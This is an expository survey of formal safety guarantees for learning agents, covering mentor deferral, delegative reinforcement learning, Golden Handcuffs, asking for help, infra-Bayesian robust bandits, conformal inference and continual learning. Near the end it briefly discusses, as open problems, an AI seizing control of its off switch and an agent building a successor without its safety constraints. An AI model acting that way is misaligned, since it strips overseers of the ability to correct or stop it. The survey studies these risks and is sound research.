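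In a 2019 post, *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe*, Cohen argued that it is hard to prove much more than asymptotic safety. Some sequence of observations would presumably convince even a good value learner that everyone was better off dead. Cosmic rays could write that sequence into its memory by flipping bits, so no such agent is safe for its whole life with probability one. Cohen was willing to accept this risk, and the argument does not rule out a proof that the chance of failure is tiny. The post ended by asking whether there was a stronger guarantee to aim for. One commenter suggested a bound on how likely the agent is to be far from optimal by a given time. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on learning theory for AI alignment, answered that delegative reinforcement learning "is safe not just asymptotically".

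### Delegative reinforcement learning

In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Kosoy studies an agent that can either act or delegate the action to an advisor and watch what happens. The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both how the world responds to actions and how the advisor behaves. It chooses its policy by Thompson sampling. If any hypothesis on its list implies that the advisor would never take the action the policy selects in the current situation, the agent delegates. The agent drops any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold η.

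Suppose one hypothesis is that a red button is harmless and the advisor presses red or green equally often. The other is that red wrecks the machine and the advisor always presses green. The agent can press green freely but has to delegate when it wants to press red. If the two hypotheses start out equally likely and the advisor presses green ten times in a row, the probability that red is harmless falls to 1 in 1,025. With η at 0.001, the agent drops that hypothesis without anyone having pressed the red button or explained what it does.

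In every state, the advisor must never take an action that destroys long-term value, and must take a best action with probability greater than some ε. As long as the true hypothesis is on the list, the agent takes only actions that the real advisor might take, so it stays out of traps. Bad luck could push the true hypothesis's probability below the threshold, but with N equally likely hypotheses the chance of this is at most about ηN, or 1 percent for ten hypotheses and η = 0.001.

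Kosoy's regret bound compares the agent with the best possible policy from the very first step, so an early fall into a trap would count in full. On a scale from 0 to 1, the regret is less than

C × [N⁶ ln N × (1/ε + A) × (τ + 1) × (1 − γ)]^(1/4),

where A is the number of actions, τ measures how costly a recoverable mistake can be, γ is the discount factor and C is an unspecified constant. The regret vanishes as the agent's horizon, 1/(1 − γ), gets longer. Delegation becomes rare too, since a horizon 10,000 times as long needs only about ten times as many delegations.

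This holds for a specific horizon that the designer must choose in advance, and that horizon may have to be very long. With ten hypotheses, ten actions, an advisor who picks a best action at least 1 percent of the time, C = 1 and τ = 0, the bound falls to 0.1 only at a horizon of about 2.5 trillion steps. An actual agent might do far better, since this is a worst-case bound and Kosoy did not try to find the tightest one.

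The proof covers worlds that have finitely many states and where the agent and the advisor choose from the same actions. *My take on Vanessa Kosoy’s take on AGI safety*, a plain-language account of this research, gives the example of a person and an AI pressing keys on the same keyboard. The proof would not cover a person and a robot cooking together, because they would act at the same time and moving a human arm is a different action from moving a robot arm.

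### Planning for the worst case

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, drop the limit on the number of states and allow any countable set of possible worlds. Their agent ranks its models by posterior probability and keeps just enough of the top ones to cover a fraction β of the total. It then picks the plan whose worst case across those models is best.

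Suppose three models have probabilities of 0.80, 0.12 and 0.08. An ordinary plan is worth 0.6 under all three, and a new plan is worth 0.9 under the two more probable models and 0 under the third. An ordinary Bayesian expects 0.828 from the new plan and chooses it. With β = 0.95, all three models count, so the new plan's worst case is 0 and the agent chooses the ordinary plan. With β = 0.9, only the two more probable models count, so the new plan's worst case is 0.9 and the agent chooses it.

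Such an agent would explore too little by itself, so it sometimes defers to a mentor. To decide when, it draws a model of the world and a model of the mentor from its posterior and estimates how well the mentor would do in that world. It defers if this estimate exceeds the agent's own worst case by more than a random margin. In the limit, the agent gets at least as much reward as the mentor and almost never defers. For any event of limited complexity, the designer can set β high enough that, with probability as close to one as desired, the agent is never the first to make it happen. This safety result covers the agent's whole life and doesn't require the designer to be able to define the event, but it assumes that the true world is among the agent's models.

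### Golden Handcuffs

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) uses a simpler method to make an agent similarly cautious. The agent is a version of AIXI. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows for rewards as low as −L, where L is large. Once the agent has learned to expect good rewards, it believes it could lose far more than it could gain by trying something new.

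With L = 999, suppose the agent expects 0.9 per step from carrying on as usual. A new plan would bring −999 forever with probability p, and otherwise the maximum reward of 1. The plan is worth 1 − 1,000p, so the agent prefers it only if p is below 0.0001. If every plan has a p of 0.002 or more, the best predicted value is −1 or lower, which triggers a mentor to take over until the agent's predicted value recovers.

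A mentor also takes over at random, so that the agent can learn strategies it would never try by itself. At step t, an agent that is in control hands over with probability t^(−1/3) to a mentor drawn from a fixed list, who stays in control for ln t/[6(1 − γ)] steps. With γ = 0.99, the chance of a handover after a million steps is only 1 percent per step, but each one lasts about 230 steps, so mentors are in control roughly 70 percent of the time. Their share falls to about 26 percent after a billion steps and about 4 percent after a trillion.

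The capability theorem compares the agent with its best mentor, excluding any mentor the agent picks too rarely. For any small margin ε, the expected number of the first T steps at which the agent is worse by at least ε grows more slowly than T^(2/3 + ε), which Ebtekar and Cohen describe as regret of order T^(2/3 + ε). This is slower than T, so the agent eventually matches or beats that mentor, to within ε, almost all the time.

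As with asymptotic optimality, the comparison starts from wherever the agent is at each step, so it doesn't count damage already done. Kosoy's regret bound would count it. Here, the safety theorem deals with keeping the agent out of traps.

### Moments that a short program can pick out

The safety theorem relies on a measure of novelty called stopping complexity. The stopping complexity of a moment in the agent's history is the length in bits of the shortest program that reads the history from the beginning and halts at that moment.

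If a warehouse robot has never opened the chemical store, a program that halts the first time the robot opens it needs only a description of what opening the store looks like in the record. If that description takes 30 bits, the stopping complexity of the moment is about 30. The thousandth opening is less novel, because a program that halts there must also count to a thousand, which takes up to about 17 more bits. Every moment early in the robot's operation is also novel, because "halt at step 500" is a short program.

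The agent's prior includes every computable environment, and some of these behave exactly like the real one until a certain program halts, then give a reward of −L forever. Until then they fit the evidence as well as the real environment does, so the agent can't have learned to dismiss them. If the program is short, such an environment still has a noticeable share of the probability when the program halts. A large enough L then lowers the predicted value to −1, and a mentor takes over. Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior instead used a similar threat of permanent punishment to paralyse AIXI.

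The stopping probability of a moment is the chance that a program made of random bits would halt exactly at that moment. If the stopping complexity is k, this probability is at least 2^(−k). Theorem 5 shows that the agent's own policy does not act whenever the probability is at least C/(L + 1), for some constant C. So if a program of K bits can recognise an event E, and L is at least 2^(K + C′) for another constant C′, the agent never takes the action that completes E until a mentor has done so. Increasing L further extends the protection to later occurrences of E. If L is 1,024 times this minimum, only mentors can bring about the first 37 occurrences.

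This guarantee covers the agent's whole life, doesn't depend on convergence, and doesn't require anyone to write E down. However, E must be recognisable from the agent's own record, so the guarantee doesn't cover harm that leaves no trace there. It also applies only to events that the agent's action completes. If E is a fire alarm that sounds after the action, the theorem guarantees only that a mentor takes over once the alarm has sounded.

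The required L doubles with each extra bit needed to describe the event. A danger that takes 100 characters of text to state, at eight bits each, would require an L of around 10^241, unless the chosen programming language had a shorter way to express it. A larger L also weakens the capability theorem. With L = 999, one mentor, γ = 0.99 and a true environment that takes 100 bits to describe, the bound on the agent's shortfall guarantees nothing until about 2 × 10²⁵ steps, and each doubling of L multiplies that wait by about 64. Ebtekar and Cohen say experiments will be needed to find out whether an acceptable balance exists. The agent is uncomputable, so any experiment has to use an approximation.

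### Where the true environment has to be in the prior

Ebtekar and Cohen assume that the true environment has some positive prior weight, w, and their results about performance depend on it:

- The agent's expected doubts about getting a negative reward s steps ahead, added up over its whole life, come to at most s × ln(1/w).
- The trigger fires at most L/(1 − γ) × ln(1/w) times on average. With L = 999, γ = 0.99 and w = 2^(−100), that is about 6.9 million steps.
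- The bound on the agent's shortfall against its mentors contains ln(1/w) in two of its five terms.

If w is zero, ln(1/w) is infinite and none of the three bounds guarantees anything. The agent might then keep asking a mentor forever, or act confidently and badly.

The safety theorem doesn't contain w. Its proof requires the prior to include environments that turn terrible at a recognisable moment, and a prior over all programs includes those even if it doesn't include the true environment. So the agent can be wrong about everything else and still avoid being the first to do something simple and unprecedented. Cohen and Hutter's earlier safety bound, by contrast, depends on how complex the true environment is. Kosoy's proof requires the true environment to be among the agent's hypotheses, both for the agent to perform well and for it to avoid traps.

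### Learning from similar situations

Another line of work does not use a prior over worlds. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), Plaut, Zhu and Russell treat each round's payoff as the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, so the product of the payoffs is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in every round. The agent never observes the payoffs. It learns only by asking a mentor, who shows what they would do in the current situation.

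Even a perfect mentor is not enough to guarantee safety if the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated. Suppose situations are numbers between 0 and 1, divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other carries an average 1 in 40,000 risk of catastrophe. An agent that has asked about 1,000 sections, and guesses wrongly in half of the rest, has about a 1 in 77,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe for a million rounds. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any agent whose rate of asking falls to zero is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even though the mentor never would.

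Their positive result therefore assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. It also assumes what they call local generalization: advice from one situation remains nearly as good in a similar one. Using the mentor's action from situation x′ in situation x changes the chance of survival by at most a constant times the distance between x and x′. In their example, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray probably carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk in fact jumps at 3 mm, a good measure of distance would place the two cases far apart.

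The algorithm follows an ordinary learning method in familiar situations and asks the mentor in unfamiliar ones. A situation is familiar if it is close to one where the mentor chose the action the agent is considering. The learning method limits the number of mistakes, and the distance rule limits the harm each mistake can do.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extended this to agents that must also earn reward in a world where their actions have lasting effects. If we ignore constants and logarithms and describe each situation by a single number, an agent that plans for 100 million steps would make about 100 mistakes, each adding a risk of at most 0.0001, for a total added risk of about 0.01. It would ask the mentor about a million times, or on 1 percent of steps. An agent that plans for more steps has a lower total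 risk because it starts with a stricter standard for what counts as familiar.

Regret in these guarantees compares the agent with a mentor who starts from the same place and then acts separately. An agent that fell into a trap the mentor avoided would therefore add to its regret on every later step. If n numbers describe a situation, both this regret and the number of questions grow roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) over T steps. Over a million steps, the agent asks about 3 percent of the time if n is 1 and 53 percent if n is 10. With n = 10, reaching 1 percent would take around 10⁴⁴ steps. The bound on questions also grows with the spread of situations the agent meets, so it can fail in a world that keeps producing new ones.

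Plaut and colleagues still assume a kind of realizability, since the mentor's policy must be in the class that the agent knows, but this is weaker than requiring the whole world to be in the prior. The harder requirement may be that the agent measures distance correctly, which amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, and they acknowledge that nobody has one.

### What the mentor has to be like

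| Work | The mentor's conduct | When the mentor must be available |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues (boxed agent) | No condition, since safety rests on the box and the prior | For whole episodes, more and more rarely |
| Kosoy | Never enters a trap, and takes a best action with probability above ε | Whenever an action might be one the advisor would never take |
| Cohen and Hutter | Never causes the harmful event | Whenever the mentor seems likely to do better than the agent's worst case |
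| Ebtekar and Cohen | No mentor on the list ever causes the harmful event | At random times, and whenever the predicted value is −1 or lower |
| Plaut and colleagues | Almost never causes a catastrophe | In every unfamiliar situation |

The guarantees are worth having only with the conditions on the mentor's conduct, because matching a reckless mentor is easy but useless. Real people make irreversible mistakes, but Kosoy wrote in the 2019 exchange that the advisor can be allowed a small chance of losing long-term value. Plaut and colleagues think a high-stakes system should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better not to build the system if no such mentor exists.

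Errors do the most damage when the agent misjudges how reliable its mentor is. *Bayesian Decision Making around Experts* (2025) reports simulations in which a learner studied data from an expert who was sometimes right. When the expert's other choices were random, the data were at worst useless. When the other choices were adversarial and the expert was rarely right, the learner came to believe it was in a different world and did worse than it would have without the data. The learner recovered once the expert was right often enough. The theorems about mentors do not cover a mentor who tries to deceive the agent.

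None of these results requires the mentor to recognise danger, which makes them less demanding than schemes in which a person must spot and veto bad actions. Cohen and Hutter point out that a mentor might never stumble on a long, intricate sequence of actions that leads to disaster, yet fail to see the danger if an agent proposed it. For example, a chemist who would never make a certain rare poison by chance might not know that it is poisonous.

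That protection is weaker when the agent hands over control halfway through. A driver who never skids may not know how to recover from a skid that someone else started. Ebtekar and Cohen note that each mentor inherits the past actions of other policies, and that researchers need to study whether mentors can then stay safe. The models also assume that the mentor answers at once, which would often be impossible if an agent acted thousands of times a second.

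### Whether matching a mentor is enough

An agent can match its mentor's reward without sharing people's goals. The operator of the boxed agent rewards answers that seem convincing, so the agent has a reason to be correct only where the operator can tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Cohen and colleagues argue that this failure is not dangerous, because people can keep correcting it. Operators who discover a wrong answer can ask the agent for the best argument against its next proposal and judge better each time. This works for errors discovered before anyone relies on the answer for something irreversible.

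A mentor's ordinary conduct can also become harmful when an agent does it at scale. A person who sends an occasional advertising email does little damage, but an agent might send ten million. Golden Handcuffs offers some protection, because "the first day with more than a thousand emails" is a simple event that no mentor has caused. It would not prevent harm that no short program could detect.

Matching a mentor is arguably enough for many purposes. A patient whose surgeon is a machine mostly wants it to be as safe as a good human surgeon. An agent may also do better than its mentor. In Kosoy's model, an advisor who picks the best action one time in ten would pick it ten times in a row only once in ten billion attempts, whereas the agent can learn to pick it nearly every time. Kosoy adds that it should be possible to prove such an agent optimal given the advisor's own beliefs about the world.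 The advisor would then have no reason to expect better results from building anything else. If those beliefs are wrong, the agent may share the error, but so would anything else the advisor chose to build.

The case is weaker for tasks no mentor has done. Golden Handcuffs treats good and bad novelty alike, so an agent with human mentors may be unable to achieve results that require superhuman performance. Kosoy raised a similar difficulty in 2019, noting that people may want an aligned AI to stop a dangerous one, which the advisor cannot do alone. This was one reason for allowing the advisor a small risk of disaster. Ebtekar and Cohen suggest using more capable or adventurous mentors, if someone can verify that they are safe.

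It is also unclear how far a regret bound ensures corrigibility. The indirect argument is that an AI that seized control of its off switch would score badly, so a proof that it scores well rules this out. *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* expresses doubt that this will work for advanced systems, which may improve their models of the world by planning and acting, as an agent does. Researchers might then have to rule out such behaviour directly before they could prove any regret bound. Ebtekar and Cohen describe a related gap in their own design. The agent might build a successor without the handcuffs, and a mentor who then took control of the original might be unable to stop the successor.

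## Guarantees for learners with no fully true hypothesis

Most of the guarantees for agents with mentors still assume that the true environment, or at least the mentor's true policy, is among the agent's hypotheses. Learning theorists relax this assumption in three main ways. They can require the learner only to match the best policy in some class, let each hypothesis describe only part of the world, or settle for a guarantee about the learner's long-run error rate.

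### Competing with the best policy in a class

Agnostic learning assumes nothing about what produces the data. The learner only has to do nearly as well as the best policy in a chosen class, judged in hindsight on the same data. A no-regret learner is one whose average shortfall tends to zero.

In the simplest setting, a bandit problem, the learner picks one of K options, called arms, in each round and sees only that arm's reward. Suppose an adversary who knows the learner's method sets the rewards just before each pick. If the method doesn't use chance, the adversary can give 0 to the arm the learner is about to pick and 1 to all the others. Exp3, a standard algorithm, picks at random but favours arms that have given high rewards. Its regret over T rounds grows roughly as √(KT). For ten arms and a million rounds, that averages about 0.003 per round, ignoring constants.

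This kind of guarantee is weak when even the best hypothesis in the class predicts poorly. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, an introduction to learning without a true hypothesis, describes a coin that lands in alternating runs of heads and tails, starting with one head and doubling in length each time. A learner that assumes a fixed bias, and guesses whichever side has come up more often, is wrong for about the first third of every run. After 20 runs, or 1,048,575 flips, it has been right about two thirds of the time. Always guessing tails would have done no better, so the learner has almost no regret against the two constant guesses. But a rule that always guesses the same side as the last flip would have been wrong only 19 times after the first flip.

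A larger class would include that rule, but the guarantee weakens as the class grows. With a million arms (K) and a million rounds (T), the bound √(KT) is also a million, so it guarantees nothing. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, call the situation hopeless for large finite classes of policies and point to impossibility results for infinite ones. They note that even in ordinary prediction, agnostic learning can take too much computation where learning with a true hypothesis is easy.

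Reinforcement learning is harder still, because a reward may depend on a long series of choices. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Kosoy's overview of her research programme, describes an agent that must enter a password of n binary digits and gets a reward only if every digit is right. With 30 digits, it needs about 537 million attempts on average, even if the true password is among its hypotheses. *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2023) constructs a related family of problems that last H steps. Unless the learner finds a hidden code, it has to learn the right action in each of a huge number of final situations, which takes on the order of 2^H queries, or about a billion for 30 steps.

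Some agnostic guarantees exist for reinforcement learning. The agenda describes bounds with two parts, one that grows more slowly than T and one proportional to T times the distance between the true environment and the nearest hypothesis. A learner whose best hypothesis is slightly wrong may therefore lose a little in every round forever.

Low regret can also be misleading when past actions change the future. Suppose that in each round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, and a player who defects alone gets 5 while the other gets 0. A learner that always defects against tit-for-tat gets 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round. It has no regret, because regret is calculated as if tit-for-tat's moves were fixed, and defecting is the best response to those moves. Yet the learner could have had 3 a round by cooperating.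 Traps can hide losses in the same way, as they do under asymptotic optimality. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues avoid the problem in their algorithms for assistance games by assuming that one round does not affect the next.

### Hypotheses that describe part of the world

Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Kosoy and others have developed, allows hypotheses that leave part of the world open instead of giving every observation a probability. In its simplest form, such a hypothesis is a credal set, a closed convex set of probability distributions, and the hypothesis is true if the real distribution is anywhere in the set. The agent values each action by its worst case,

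value(a) = the minimum, over every P in the set, of the average reward of a under P,

and picks the action with the highest value.

*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) illustrates the rule with Ellsberg's urns. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. People usually pay less for a $100 bet on the second urn, whichever colour they bet on. No single probability of red can explain this, because it would make the values of the red and black bets add up to $100. But if the chance of red could be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, each bet on the second urn is worth $40 in the worst case, compared with $50 for the first urn. An agent that chooses its colour by tossing a fair coin can expect $50 from the second urn whatever the proportions. Randomising can therefore help an agent that plans for the worst case, although a Bayesian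 agent never needs to do it.

Planning for the worst case can protect an agent from a better predictor. In an example from *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, a powerful predictor called Omega asks an agent one of two independent questions, each with an even chance of "yes". The agent wins $1.10 for a right answer, loses $1 for a wrong one, and may decline to bet. A Bayesian who thinks he has an even chance of being right will bet. But he would get both questions right only a quarter of the time, and otherwise Omega can ask one that he will get wrong. He therefore loses an average of 47.5 cents (0.25 × 1.10 − 0.75 × 1 = −0.475). An agent that plans for the worst case, with a credal set that leaves open how Omega chooses the question, will decline. The Bayesian could also decline if he had an accurate model of Omega, but modelling a stronger predictor raises the grain-of-truth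 problem again.

### The robust bandit game

Kosoy and Pathak study a game in which each hypothesis assigns a credal set to every arm. The learner knows the arms, the possible outcomes, the list of hypotheses, the number of rounds T, and how arm and outcome determine the reward. The adversary secretly picks one hypothesis, h*, to be true. Each round then has four steps:

1. The learner picks an arm x.
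2. The adversary picks any distribution from the credal set that h* assigns to x.
3. The learner sees an outcome y drawn from that distribution.
4. The learner gets the reward r(x, y).

The adversary can react to everything the learner has done, as long as it stays within the credal sets. The benchmark is

V* = the highest, over all arms x, of the worst average reward that h* allows for x.

V* is the expected reward per round that a player who knew h*, but not what the adversary would do, could guarantee. Regret over T rounds is T × V* minus the learner's expected total reward.

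### What the learner never has to find out

A much simplified version of a traffic example from Kosoy's 2024 thesis shows how a learner can meet this benchmark without learning the truth. Every day, all the drivers in a town go to the beach or the cinema, and the city sets its traffic lights in advance. The average wait in minutes depends on the setting:

| Lights favour | Wait for beach drivers | Wait for cinema drivers |
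|---|---|---|
| The beach road | 1 | 5 |
| The cinema road | 5 | 1 |
| Neither | 2 | 2 |

The true hypothesis is that drivers may split between the two roads in any way. Under it, the shortest wait the learner can guarantee is 2 minutes, by favouring neither road. Suppose the learner starts by favouring neither road, and the adversary sends everyone to the beach every day. The learner cannot tell the true hypothesis from the false one that everyone always goes to the beach. If it adopts the false one and favours the beach road, the wait falls to 1 minute, which is better than the 2-minute benchmark.

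If everyone goes to the cinema on day 101, the wait is 5 minutes. The learner then knows that both destinations are possible and favours neither road from then on. Over the 101 days the waits add up to 2 + 99 + 5 = 106 minutes, against 202 for the benchmark. The adversary does the most damage by switching on day 2, but even then the learner falls only 3 minutes behind, and this can happen only once. Kosoy and Pathak make this point about their own learner, which need not learn "directions that the adversary never uses". The adversary can exploit the learner's ignorance of a direction only by using that direction, and the learner learns it as a result.

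When outcomes are noisy, a single observation cannot establish a new direction. Kosoy and Pathak's learner therefore keeps an ellipsoid that represents what it has seen so far. It picks the arm with the best worst case, discounting outcomes outside the ellipsoid more the further out they lie, and plays that arm repeatedly to average out the noise. When the average outcome falls far enough outside the ellipsoid, the learner enlarges the ellipsoid and picks again. Each enlargement increases the volume by at least a fixed factor, so the number of enlargements grows only as log T.

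If λ is the weight the learner gives to distance from the ellipsoid, total regret is at most about λ log T + T/λ, ignoring further logarithms. Setting λ to √T balances the two terms and gives regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors. No learner can do much better, because the game includes a bandit problem for which √T is the known limit. Kosoy and Pathak's first version used stretches of fixed length and achieved only T^(2/3). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found the improvement while working from their notes.

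The theorem requires the arms and the outcomes to form Euclidean balls and the reward to be linear. Each hypothesis is a set of linear equations linking the arm to the average outcome, and the set of solutions must not be tangent or nearly tangent to the outcome ball. Under these conditions the learner runs in polynomial time. Maximising a worst case is hard in general, but here the inner minimum can be rewritten as a maximum. A known algorithm can then solve the resulting single maximisation, which has six quadratic constraints.

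The constants in the regret bound are large. If arms and outcomes are points in a disc, rewards run from −1 to 1, and the geometry is as favourable as possible, the explicit bound on average regret falls to 0.1 only after about 200 trillion rounds. The learner may do far better in practice, since the proof is meant to establish the rate at which regret grows.

### Small changes that make learning hard

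Kosoy and Pathak also prove that several nearby problems are NP-hard. An efficient learner for any of them would give fast randomised algorithms for every problem in NP. In three of them, finding the best arm is hard even for a player who knows the true hypothesis:

- The outcomes form a simplex, like the possible ways to divide a total into shares.
- The arms form a polytope such as a cube. In n dimensions a cube has only 2n faces but 2ⁿ corners, and the best arm may be at any of them.
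- The outcomes' coefficients in the equations depend on the arm.

If the arms form a simplex instead, the corners are few and Exp3 is enough.

A fourth problem is easy for a player who knows the true hypothesis but hard for a learner. Each arm and each hypothesis is a group of k people, and the adversary shows the same network of friendships in every round. That network is consistent with every group of k mutual friends in it, so a learner with low regret has to find such a group. Finding one is the clique problem, which is NP-complete. The learner can leave much of the truth unlearned in this game too, but computing a good action is still hard.

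### When the worst case is very bad

The guarantee is only as strong as its benchmark, V*. Suppose the true hypothesis about traffic also allows that, on any day, an accident could make everyone wait an hour, whatever the lights do. The worst case is then 60 minutes for every setting, so a city that always favoured the empty road would meet the benchmark. Even without accidents, the city would have satisfied the guarantee if it had favoured neither road while everyone went to the beach, although favouring neither doubles the wait. Kosoy's thesis describes this weaker notion of regret as the tradeoff for assuming less about the environment.

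These guarantees still assume a weaker form of realizability, in which at least one partial description on the learner's list must be true. When several are true, the regret bound applies to each, so the learner approaches the highest value that any of them guarantees. A designer could ensure that at least one is true by adding the hypothesis that anything can happen, but that hypothesis guarantees only the worst possible outcome. A more specific hypothesis gives a stronger guarantee but is more likely to be false.

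Identifiability is no longer necessary, and the target must stay fixed only in the ways that the true hypothesis describes. Mistakes must still be survivable. Robust bandits meet this condition because each arm has the same credal set in every round, so no action can lead to a trap. For the same reason, no hypothesis can express that an opponent copies the learner's last move, and a learner that always defects against tit-for-tat has no regret in this game either.

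*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) extends the regret bounds to a wider class of problems that includes reinforcement learning with finitely many states, but without an efficient algorithm. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* describes an earlier theorem that covers hypotheses about worlds with finitely many states and no traps, and that holds whatever the adversary does.

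That post, published on LessWrong, calls the theory's general performance guarantees "pretty weak", though better than the classical ones. Its main objection is that low regret against a worst case permits bad behaviour whenever conditions are better than the worst case. Suppose an agent has learned that touching a hot stove always causes a loss of 5, and that the rest of its day may cause a loss of up to 10. If the rest of the day causes a loss of only 4, touching the stove raises the total to 9. The regret bound permits this because 9 is still less than the 10 the agent could lose in the worst case without touching the stove.

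More detailed hypotheses can narrow the gap. In another example from the post, with numbers added here, the agent sees a series of 0s and 1s, and every 1 causes a loss of 1. The 1s are at exactly the positions not divisible by any square number above 1, about 60.8 percent of the total. No hypothesis with finitely many states predicts the whole series, but one can require a 0 at every multiple of 4 or 9 and leave the rest open. Its worst case has 1s at all the remaining positions, 66.7 percent of the total. The actual series causes 0.059 less loss per round, so a learner with low regret cannot have a lasting bad habit that loses more than 0.059 per round. Also requiring a 0 at multiples of 25 lowers this limit to 0.032.

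Nobody knows how many such hypotheses an agent would need to account for ordinary good luck. The post considers adding a hypothesis that unexplained losses average at most some amount, but the average must be taken over some time frame. If good and bad stretches keep getting longer, like the runs of the doubling coin, any fixed time frame eventually becomes too short.

The post also describes an agent that reads Morse code in its observations. Each message promises a large reward for taking a worse action now, but the reward never comes. With a suitably contrived prior, the agent obeys the messages for a substantial part of its life, whether it is Bayesian or infra-Bayesian. A prior that favours simple hypotheses might prevent this.

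Kosoy replied in the comments that a natural algorithm would touch the stove only if some plausible hypothesis made that worthwhile, and that any agent able to learn has to explore. She accepted that the regret bound alone does not rule out touching the stove. She proposed a stricter standard, convergence to a policy that stays optimal under small disturbances, but withdrew it after noticing that two hypotheses can both be true while no policy is optimal for both. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* listed reinforcement learning and computational cost among the open directions for this theory. The 2025 and 2026 papers made progress on both, but they still measure regret against a worst case, so the objection about kinder worlds applies to them too.

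### Guarantees about error rates only

A designer who doubts even partial hypotheses can settle for controlling how often the system is wrong. Conformal inference does this by adding a margin of error to the predictions of any model. It measures the model's past errors and outputs a range wide enough to have covered, say, 90 percent of them. If the order of the data carries no information, the next value falls inside the range about 90 percent of the time, but this rate may not hold if conditions change.

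Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, correct the range after every round. Let α be the target error rate, and let errₜ be 1 if the range missed the true value in round t and 0 otherwise. The method builds its range to cover a fraction 1 − αₜ of past errors, and updates αₜ by

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ),

where γ is a small step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.0045, which widens the next range, and a hit raises it by 0.0005. Nine hits undo one miss, so αₜ can hold steady only if the method misses a tenth of the time.

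The proof takes a few lines. If αₜ falls below 0, the method outputs every possible value, so it cannot miss and αₜ rises again. If αₜ goes above 1, the method outputs nothing, so it must miss and αₜ falls. αₜ therefore stays between −γ and 1 + γ, and adding up the updates over T rounds shows that the average error rate differs from α by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ)/(γT).

If α₁ is also 0.1, this is 181/T, so after about 9,000 rounds the error rate is within 2 percentage points of the target. The result holds for every sequence of data, even one that an adversary chooses in response to the predictions. It doesn't require realizability or identifiability, and what is being learned can change over time.

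Gibbs and Candès tested the method on stock volatility and on county results from the 2020 US presidential election, which they ordered by time zone to imitate election night. With a fixed αₜ, coverage fell well below 90 percent for Fannie Mae shares during the 2008 financial crisis and at changes of time zone. With the adaptive method, coverage stayed near 90 percent throughout. The method's performance depends on the step size γ, since a small step makes it react slowly and a large one makes the ranges swing between too wide and too narrow. In later work, Gibbs and Candès adjusted the algorithm to tune γ automatically.

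Predictions can have correct coverage without being useful. Suppose each of the model's errors is larger than all the earlier ones, and αₜ has fallen to 0.0003. The range then extends about as far as the largest past error, so it misses the true value, and αₜ drops to −0.0042. For the next nine rounds the range includes every possible value, αₜ climbs back to 0.0003, and the cycle repeats. Coverage is exactly 90 percent, but every prediction is either wrong or uninformative.

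The guarantee also doesn't control which predictions are wrong. If one request in ten is dangerous, a system could handle all the ordinary ones correctly, fail on every dangerous one, and still meet a 10 percent error target. The method requires the true answer after each round, which is rarely available when the question is what someone values.

A stricter target does not prevent a fatal error, because the method becomes more cautious only after a miss. Suppose the target is one error in a million and γ stays at 0.005. The first miss lowers αₜ by about 0.005, and each later hit raises it by only 0.000000005. If the first miss is survivable, the method then outputs every possible value for about a million rounds.

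## Formal models of a world that keeps producing novelty

A method that widens its error margins after each miss can recover from a surprise if the surprise is survivable, but some worlds never stop producing surprises. The harm depends partly on whether the learner could have expressed the new thing beforehand. Suppose a household robot knows that its owner wants a clear desk for most of the year and wants every paper left alone in tax season. The robot has to change its behaviour every year, but it can expect each change. If the owner starts collecting old letters and none of the robot's hypotheses covers letters, updating on more evidence won't add one that does.

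### When the best agents never stop learning

Researchers call a problem continual when an agent does best by adapting forever. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) formalises this idea. It starts with a basis, which is a set of fixed behaviours such as everything a neural network of a given size could do with its weights frozen. It then describes any agent as switching between members of the basis as its experience grows. An agent is a continual learner if it never settles permanently on one member, and a problem is continual reinforcement learning if all the best available agents are continual learners.

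Abel and colleagues tested two versions of Q-learning in an environment that switches among ten grid worlds. The worlds look the same to the agent but have different walls and rewards, and at each step there is a 0.001 chance that the current world is replaced by another. One version used a constant step size of 0.1, and the other used a step size that shrank to zero. The constant version received more reward on average over 250 runs.

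A learner that averages everything it has seen adapts slowly to change because old observations count as much as new ones. Suppose a quantity has been 0 for 1,000 observations, then jumps to 1 and stays there. The averaging learner needs 9,000 new observations for its estimate to reach 0.9, while a learner that moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards each new observation needs 22.

Whether an agent counts as having stopped learning depends on the basis. For example, an agent might work out from recent rewards which of ten worlds it is in, then play that world's best policy. Its behaviour keeps changing, but the rule it follows is fixed, so the agent has converged if the basis includes that rule. Abel and colleagues prove that, outside a special case, every continual problem stops being continual under some other basis. They argue that the choice isn't arbitrary in practice, because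 memory and computing power limit which behaviours a designer can include in the basis.

A world that never stops changing can still satisfy the realizability assumption in alignment guarantees. A Bayesian agent whose hypotheses correctly describe the switching can learn the pattern and keep adjusting within it. Such a world also doesn't have to contain traps. *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) shows that an agent can still be a continual learner under the kind of assumptions that make its long-run results independent of its early history.

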